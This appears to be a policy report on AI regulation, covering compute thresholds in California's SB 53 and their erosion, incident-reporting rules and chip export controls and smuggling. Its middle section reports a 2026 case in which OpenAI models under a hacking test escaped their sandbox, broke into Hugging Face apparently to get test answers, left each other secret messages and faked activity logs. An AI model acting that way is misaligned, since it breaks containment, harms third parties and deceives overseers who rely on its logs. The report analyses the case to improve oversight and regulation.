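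A leaky control can still be useful if it delays attackers while defenders prepare. Anthropic limited its release of Mythos for this reason. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restrictions might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They call chip export controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. Altman and Pachocki go further and want an international organisation able to coordinate a slowdown in frontier development so that safety work and society's defences can catch up.

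Delay only helps if somebody uses the time to build defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is badly suited to building them. Congress must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities must act, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies much faster. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. A government that gave up its controls before building these defences would have neither.

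## Do the laws cover the development that matters?

Chip checks, audits and consent rules can enforce a law only against the models and events it covers. In the three state laws, coverage depends largely on two definitions. One uses training compute to identify the covered models, and the other specifies which incidents developers must report. The compute definition becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. The incident definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

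### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability halves every h months. It then falls tenfold in about 3.3h months, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. The value of h depends on the ability and on how researchers measure it, and the values used here are assumptions that show how much it matters. Take an ability that needed 10^27 operations when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If h is eight months, developers could reach that ability with 10^26 operations, and so stay under the law's threshold, by mid-December 2027. If h is four months, they could do so by early November 2026, and if it is twelve months, by January 2029.

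Newer abilities stay covered for longer. The compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so the largest runs are moving further above the threshold. If an ability first appears in a run of 10^28 operations, the compute needed to reach it would take 6.6h months to fall to 10^26, which is more than four years if h is eight months. The threshold should therefore cover the first developer to reach a new dangerous ability, but it is much worse at covering the smaller developers that follow. The state has some time to act before those developers can reach the same ability with runs below the threshold.

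California's legislators knew they were making this trade. In the findings at the start of the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need a further law. Some models below the threshold were already causing concern when the law passed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. Weak safeguards don't give a model dangerous abilities, but they matter more as small models become more capable.

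### Distillation, fine-tuning and computation during use

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the "student", on the outputs of an existing one, the "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 10^25. SB 53 counts the compute for a model's original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention the compute used to train the teacher or to generate its outputs. A regulator could argue that some of that compute was used to train the student. On the plain reading, though, the student used a tenth of the 10^26 threshold and is not a frontier model.

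If the teacher's developer also made the student, the developer still has to follow its safety framework for the teacher. But the framework doesn't cover the student, and the law only encourages the developer to report incidents involving the student. If a different company made the student by collecting the teacher's public answers, that company may have no duties under the law.

California's law counts fine-tuning toward its compute threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total passes the threshold and the law applies. The law is less clear if a second company does the extra training. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. Neither company has done that alone, so the result could be a frontier model without a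 frontier developer. A court might avoid this outcome by attributing all the compute to the second company, but the text does not clearly require it. Fine-tuning that only removes a model's refusals may add very little to the total.

The count leaves out extra computation during use, as Hooker objected. A model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason at much greater length before it replies. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more computation during use. The second figure is a hundredth of the state threshold and a tenth of the EU's. Users pay for the extra computation each time they run the model, which makes mass use expensive but is less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs one good answer.

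Training spread across several sites or companies adds to the problem, because it makes the total harder for an outsider to establish.

### Other ways to draw the line

Capability tests, the usual supplement to a compute threshold, measure the danger directly, so a student model with dangerous biological knowledge would fail one however little compute its training used. But someone would have to test the models below the threshold to find the dangerous ones, and, as with Hooker's percentage rule, a developer would not know in advance whether the law covered its model.

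Revenue is much easier to check. SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a large company cannot get under the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But it uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose sales surge in February does not count as "large" until the following January. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would help cover well-funded companies with modest sales, but a small company with a dangerous model would still fall outside it.

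California law already requires periodic review of its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider how simple the definitions are, whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and new laws in the state generally take effect the following January, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments*. A recommendation made at the start of 2027 would therefore normally change developers' duties in January 2028. If the compute needed for a fixed ability halves every eight months, it would fall by nearly two-thirds in that year.

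Reformers also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. The EU can revise its threshold of 10^25 operations, but the AI Act has no automatic formula for this. One group of researchers, whose work Ansari describes, recommends raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. That makes sense if the purpose is to single out the leading developers, whose training runs keep growing. But catching every model with a given dangerous ability would require lowering the threshold as training gets more efficient, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

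A fourth remedy is to attach the rules to the developer instead of the model. Once a company qualified, perhaps through its spending, its duties would cover everything it developed, including distilled models and models still in training. The state would not have to calculate each model's total compute. SB 53 partly takes this approach. Its heaviest duties fall on large companies, but they mostly concern those companies' frontier models. This remedy would not cover a small company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model. Newsom had a similar worry when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also starts from a compute threshold.

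### The Hugging Face incident

The compute threshold was not the problem when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

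Politico reported that the event fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

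1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The models attacked Hugging Face's systems, not OpenAI's weights, and there were no reported injuries.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The type of conduct fits, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. But the known harm was far below the law's catastrophic scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
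3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but this also requires an injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

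Only the fourth is open to much dispute. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its elements shortly after the disclosure and concluded that the law "arguably" did not require a report.

They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because it was unclear from the early accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs looks much more like deceiving a developer than breaking into Hugging Face does. Snow had testified before the investigation was published, but his office was still defending the law's narrow scope in September, when it told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every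 cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The law's exception for evaluations probably does not apply to OpenAI's test. The exception covers deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the wording is narrower than that.

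The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage somewhat, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury. It is also reasonable to argue the opposite, because hundreds of agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and falsified records, which is close to what the legislature feared. But a developer deciding whether it must report an incident can easily choose the reading that exempts it. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law requires people to know how serious an incident was before they report it, when the purpose of reporting is to find out.

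New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would leave the same doubt. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those events either.

### What the law did cover

SB 53 addresses unreleased models by requiring a large developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. If OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if the attack was not a reportable incident. Politico's summary may therefore be too broad about enforcement. However, the state's November suit relied on general law rather than SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

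Even if the incident had been reportable, the public might have learned very little. The state's form covers little more than the date and a short description, and the reports are exempt from the public records law. The public will get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. OpenAI's voluntary statement in July was more informative than the report the law would have required, although OpenAI chose what to include.

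State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. But OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were by then asking for a stronger law.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Its main proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

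The quoted proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and it would apply before anyone is injured. But it is tailored rather closely to that attack. Just before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That escape might not count if the model exposed nobody's confidential information. The proposal also requires monitoring but does not mention reporting the findings to the state.

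Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports on model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed, and on events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. Developers would also have to report periodically on their non-public models. An agency could adjust the definitions as officials learned more, and investigate when a company's report left out important details. Companies could report less urgent events later and in batches. This seems a better answer to the July incident than OpenAI's, because the next serious event may not involve a third party's data.

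Critics focused on OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that smaller developers could not afford the new duties, which would give OpenAI a protective "moat". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Kimura also thought the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI said its new protections caused great cost and delay.

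The moat argument is weaker if the new duties keep SB 53's compute threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations on H100s, working at 34% of their peak rate, takes about 82 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost over $160 million, so the duties would be unlikely to cover a typical start-up. The argument would be stronger if legislators lowered the threshold to deal with erosion, because the duties would then cover smaller companies with cheaper training runs.

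Others doubted OpenAI's consistency. In 2025 OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* recommended treating developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a parallel scheme such as the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found the company's talk of supporting SB 53 "a little funny" after its earlier conduct. He still welcomed the proposal, because many policymakers had not realised that a model could be dangerous before its release. A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for slowing them down. These doubts give legislators a good reason to write their own version of the amendment, though they don't make it a bad idea.

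OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, and California does not appear to have changed SB 53. On 9 September Newsom signed two other laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent verifiers and a state registry of AI auditors. These laws are meant to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but they do not widen the definition of a critical safety incident. A law firm's review of the session, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (Mondaq), lists no amendment to SB 53 among the most notable bills. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still included better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

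### How the gaps affect the four views

The thresholds should still catch the first developer to reach a new danger, which gives some support to enforcement through chips. But a meter on OpenAI's chips would not have shown that the models had broken into Hugging Face. Erosion also weakens the case for chip enforcement more than it weakens the other views, because chip enforcement depends on compute.

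The incident is better evidence for audits. Outsiders discovered the faked logs because OpenAI chose to let them investigate. With a legal right of access, they would not need the company's permission. People who want to limit companies' power would add that one of the models was stronger than anything the public could use and was running without its usual filters. They would want the state to know about such models before anything goes wrong, but OpenAI's amendment would mainly require the company to monitor itself.

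Supporters of resilience can point out that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. But a technology company is better equipped to do this than a small hospital. Resilience also depends on warnings reaching other possible victims, so a narrow duty to report is a problem for this view too.

Better records and tests could settle much of the dispute. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027. If it shows no reports for a year in which three leading developers disclosed break-ins by their models, the law's definition of an incident is too narrow for the reports to warn anyone. Researchers could also test models trained above and below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations for the same dangerous abilities, and measure how long after each ability appears above the threshold it appears below it. A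 gap of several years would give governments time to prepare. If the gap is a few months, they will need capability tests or rules that cover everything a developer builds.

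## Can advanced chips be kept from barred buyers?

A government can enforce a compute threshold only against developers it can reach. The United States relies on export controls to hold back the rest, especially those in China. These controls have been in force for more than four years, long enough to test the claim that chips are easier to govern than software. By the best estimates, smugglers have moved several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in that time. Sellers and investigators have stopped some very large orders. Chinese companies got still more computing power by renting chips abroad or lawfully buying weaker ones, neither of which customs inspectors had reason to stop.

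### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The largest case involves servers built by Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the March 2026 charges against a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege the three steered orders through a company in Southeast Asia that claimed to be the final user. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

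Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea does not prove Liaw's guilt, but EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask. Super Micro is not a defendant and told the Associated Press that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

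The $510 million of servers contained roughly 18,000 chips, if each server cost $230,000 and held eight chips as fast as an H100. Running at 34% of their peak rate, these chips could complete 10^26 operations in about six months. A few weeks of smuggling could therefore give a developer enough chips to train a model as large as those the US state laws cover.

Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real machines were already in China. They say the accused group reused some of the replicas to deceive a Commerce Department inspector that December. Both checks depended on what a visitor could see in a warehouse. A replica has no working chip, so it could not have signed a reply to a location check. A customer that leaves thousands of scarce, expensive servers in storage should face more questions in any case.

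In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment alleging that he smuggled servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. *5G CATS*, an engineering paper on preventing chip trafficking, names Malaysia and Singapore as the alleged transit countries.

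The third case, described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, is a sale that was never completed. In October 2023, a man acting for a company in Thailand ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. He certified that they would not go to China and paid over $20 million in advance. During a compliance review, he asked the seller to add two associates to the emails. The seller noticed that one of them ran a company based in China, and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer.

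These fairly ordinary checks stopped the sale of 600 servers with controlled chips. The same man allegedly returned to the same seller in April 2024 on behalf of a second Thai company and asked for 500 more, but that deal failed too. A refused customer can also try a different seller, who may not know about the refusal. Prosecutors charged the man and the two associates in March 2026, more than two years after the first order, and none of the charges has been proved in court.

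Prosecutors have also won convictions. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the prosecutor called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets, and more than $50 million of its funding came from people and companies with ties to China.

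The buyers in these cases had the right papers but little or no business that would need the chips. In a Florida case against four people, announced in the Justice Department's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the buyer was a property company. Prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal, EconoTimes reports. The alleged routes ran through countries where, at the time, a seller often needed no licence. Once the chips had left, the seller knew only what the buyer chose to report. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that investigators had to reconstruct the diversions months or years later from shipping and payment records.

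Sellers could catch more of these schemes by checking whether a buyer has the customers, money and electricity to use what it orders. But a better-funded front company would pass more of those checks, and a seller that earns millions from an order has a reason to skip them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was a much bigger buyer and had a real business. It denies wrongdoing, and nobody has charged it with a crime. Most of the official dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises.

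- 2022 to 2025: Megaspeed imports $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, cites reports that this made it the largest such importer in Southeast Asia.
- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation into whether the company is diverting chips to China.
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
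- June 2025: US agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive. Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later takes over the criminal investigation.
- Early November 2026: The press reports a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the former head of Megaspeed, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and no court has ruled on it.
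- 23 November 2026: Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them controlled US goods.

About 17 months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed and Commerce's decision to restrict other sellers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on Commerce's list for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical article on a conservative news site. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and has asked whether Nvidia's list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Two sources told reporters that Singapore had received only limited American help in tracing servers.

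Commerce says in its defence that it found the case itself, that the agents it sent to the site followed procedure, and that it then supported a criminal investigation. The departments also point to their wider record, which Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives as 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. None of this explains the delay. Megaspeed had known of officials' interest since the inspection in June 2025, so the delay can't be explained by the need to avoid alerting a suspect, which sometimes keeps officials quiet.

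Bessent also blamed Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client. Nvidia says it has set up a committee to oversee export compliance. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether the company influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

The $4.6 billion figure counts imports and does not show that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The company rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Apex Enterprise Solutions, also on the list, is reportedly an Alibaba unit, and Alibaba calls its listing "erroneous". If the servers never left Southeast Asia, Megaspeed could be innocent of smuggling and still have given a Chinese developer the computing power that the controls were meant to deny it.

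### The missing Footnote 4

The Entity List normally restricts goods that are already subject to US export rules. Commerce gives some listed companies an additional label, Footnote 4, which extends the restriction to more foreign-made goods that contain or are made with American technology. None of the seven companies received this label. McGuire argues that the listing will therefore have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

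BIS, the Commerce agency that runs the controls, rejects this. Its spokesman said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the better argument on the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction worldwide. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence.

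McGuire's objection is stronger for cheaper hardware. Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made networking equipment and weaker AI chips, which it would need to keep a data centre running. Nobody outside Commerce knows whether the department left out the footnote deliberately.

The Entity List does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia may do more about those, since its trade ministry said it would advise the country's data centres not to provide space or services to any of the seven companies.

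### Whether Commerce lacks capacity or willingness

Six investigations are few for a trade that prosecutors value in billions of dollars, and the cases are slow. Commerce says its financial penalties for export violations have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but RedState notes that Commerce gave no underlying figures. A single large settlement could account for much of such a rise.

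More investigators would help to trace shipments and inspect warehouses, but the Commerce Department already had the evidence and authority it needed to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Before that listing, the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. The newspaper cites a Reuters report that the administration, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek.

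A government may have good reasons to relax enforcement in exchange for calmer relations with another power. But anyone judging the controls by their results has to distinguish failures caused by smuggling from those caused by officials choosing not to enforce the rules.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers often count chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing performance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and the research institute Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), have produced broad estimates. A later analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses trade statistics, while C4ADS counted individual shipments.

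| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Probability model that extrapolates from known cases | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | Through 2025 | Diverted or missing chips in indictments and news investigations | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | Through 2025 | Estimate that allows for undetected smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence; median 660,000 |
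| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–25 | Comparison of Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade | Gap of about $3.2 billion in servers |
| C4ADS | 2023–25 | Shipments that documents explicitly describe as containing restricted chips | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |

The results differ so much partly because they measure different things. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low because it used six months of government records and counted only chips the documents named. The CNAS estimate covers one year and counts chips of any speed, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

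Epoch AI's range is the most useful for judging the controls. Epoch says the documented chips equal about a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or produced at home, which puts that lawful total at around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If so, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the bottom of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the top. Even a fifth would be a serious leak in the controls, and the top estimate would make smuggling China's main source of AI chips.

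Most of this uncertainty concerns smuggling that nobody has found. The low end of the range is almost the same as the documented total, so it would be accurate only if investigators and journalists had already uncovered nearly everything, which seems unlikely. However, some of the documented smuggling is unproven, because the total draws on indictments that courts have yet to test.

Trade data provides a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smugglers have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from China, which has no American-style ban on importing the chips. Mismatches can also arise when goods pass through a third port or when two customs services classify them differently. Epoch AI therefore says only that the gap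 is consistent with smuggling.

### Chips that China can buy lawfully

Smuggled chips may outnumber those that China has bought lawfully from foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the lawful purchases at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. About 224,000 of those H100-equivalents come from about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China until April 2025.

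The conversion understates the H20's usefulness because it reflects how well a chip trains models, and the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model for users. Extra computation during use also makes models more capable, so a limit based on training performance may let through important chips.

The government has since loosened its policy on a stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. President Trump said that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

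Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the licences require the exporter to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese buyer must also vet its own customers. BIS would have trouble checking either condition inside China, where it cannot simply send inspectors. It can be misled even in a Southeast Asian warehouse, and it would probably learn even less from a Chinese data centre.

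Licensed sales have so far done little to replace smuggling. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. But the policy allowing these sales remains, and if either government or Nvidia changed its mind, licensed sales could supply China with more computing power than any of the smuggling rings that prosecutors have described. Licensed sales don't circumvent the rules, so those who think the rule is too generous have to persuade Congress to change it.

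### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use advanced chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way, and accuses the Commerce Department of continuing to allow it despite warnings.

The government's announcements made the problem worse. In May 2025 Commerce said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that, under an older requirement, they still needed a licence to ship chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped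 in the meantime.

The November 2026 rule covers both the rented computing power and the supply of chips to the region. Its limit, equal to about 758 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. Companies cannot avoid it by using an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence if someone else uses the chips to train a model and then supplies it to a restricted company. Otherwise, a Chinese company could hire a foreign firm to train its models.

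Sellers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. This requirement would have affected the alleged Super Micro and Thai schemes, in which buyers could name a destination that required no licence. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. The exemption saves companies such as Microsoft and Google a lot of paperwork, but a company's nationality is weak evidence that it is honest, since several of the accused smugglers ran American companies.

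Enforcement against a foreign data centre depends mostly on its need for more chips. An operator that already serves restricted customers above the limit has 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. If it doesn't, BIS can cut off its future supply, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator that already has all the chips it wants could therefore ignore the rule for several years.

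Customers could also avoid the rule in some ways. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos, but the same chips can train other models. A customer could also rent fewer than 758 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run finished models for its users.

A data centre that loses business could also challenge BIS's authority in court. It could cite the agency's earlier advice, quoted by WilmerHale, that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules. A new statute would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority.

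### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon pass tougher curbs on chip sales. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to approve. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance, but both houses still have to vote on the final text and the president has to sign it.

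The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. It would address the weakness common to most of the prosecuted cases, that sellers have to take the buyer's word for where the chips are. It would do little about chips already in China.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would also let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution. The president and Commerce now make these decisions alone, and a president could still veto the resolution. The bill now covers remote access too, which could strengthen the legal basis for BIS's November rule.

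The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would have the administration impose controls abroad if negotiations failed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Smuggling matters less if China can make enough good chips itself, so this bill may have the largest effect in the long run. Negotiators softened it slightly so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

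Nvidia helped defeat an earlier chip bill in 2025, and the White House had not endorsed the three current bills by mid-November. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills, says the aim is to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment and to tag every chip that leaves the United States.

### What prosecutions cannot show

Seventeen defendants could represent most of the smuggling trade or a small part of it. Prosecutors can charge only the people they find, who may be the careless ones. In the Thai case, investigators obtained a text message in which one defendant allegedly wrote that nobody could use the group's conversations as evidence. A smuggler who wrote nothing down might never be charged. A rise in prosecutions could come from more smuggling or from better detection.

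A random audit would avoid this problem because it doesn't start from suspects. Suppose Commerce chose 1,000 chips at random from sellers' records of shipments to the five newly restricted countries, and asked for proof of where each one was. If the owners could not account for 50, about 5% of all the chips would probably be missing, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Inspectors would have to follow up, because some of the 50 might be broken. They would also have to test the chips electronically, or replicas could pass. Repeating the audit every year would show whether the controls were improving.

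Prices in China would help show how much the remaining controls matter. Chinese developers can afford far fewer servers if smuggled ones cost three times the normal price, but only slightly fewer if they cost 10% more.

The first useful figures on rented chips could come from the licence applications due by 17 February 2027. BIS should learn from them how much computing power foreign data centres report supplying to Chinese companies, and it could publish the total without naming customers. Comparing that total with the data centres' chip imports and electricity use, which Malaysia plans to make its operators disclose, would show how much they had left out.

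## Can rules hold once models are copied or built abroad?

Export controls can slow a foreign developer that wants to train its own frontier model. They help much less if that developer can get an American one, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Someone could steal the weights, a rival could train a model on the American model's answers, or the American developer could publish the weights. The state laws are poorly suited to these cases because they apply only to companies that train models above the compute threshold, so a thief who only runs stolen weights has no duties under them. Criminal law covers the theft, but it can be enforced only where police can arrest the thief.

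### What it takes to protect weights

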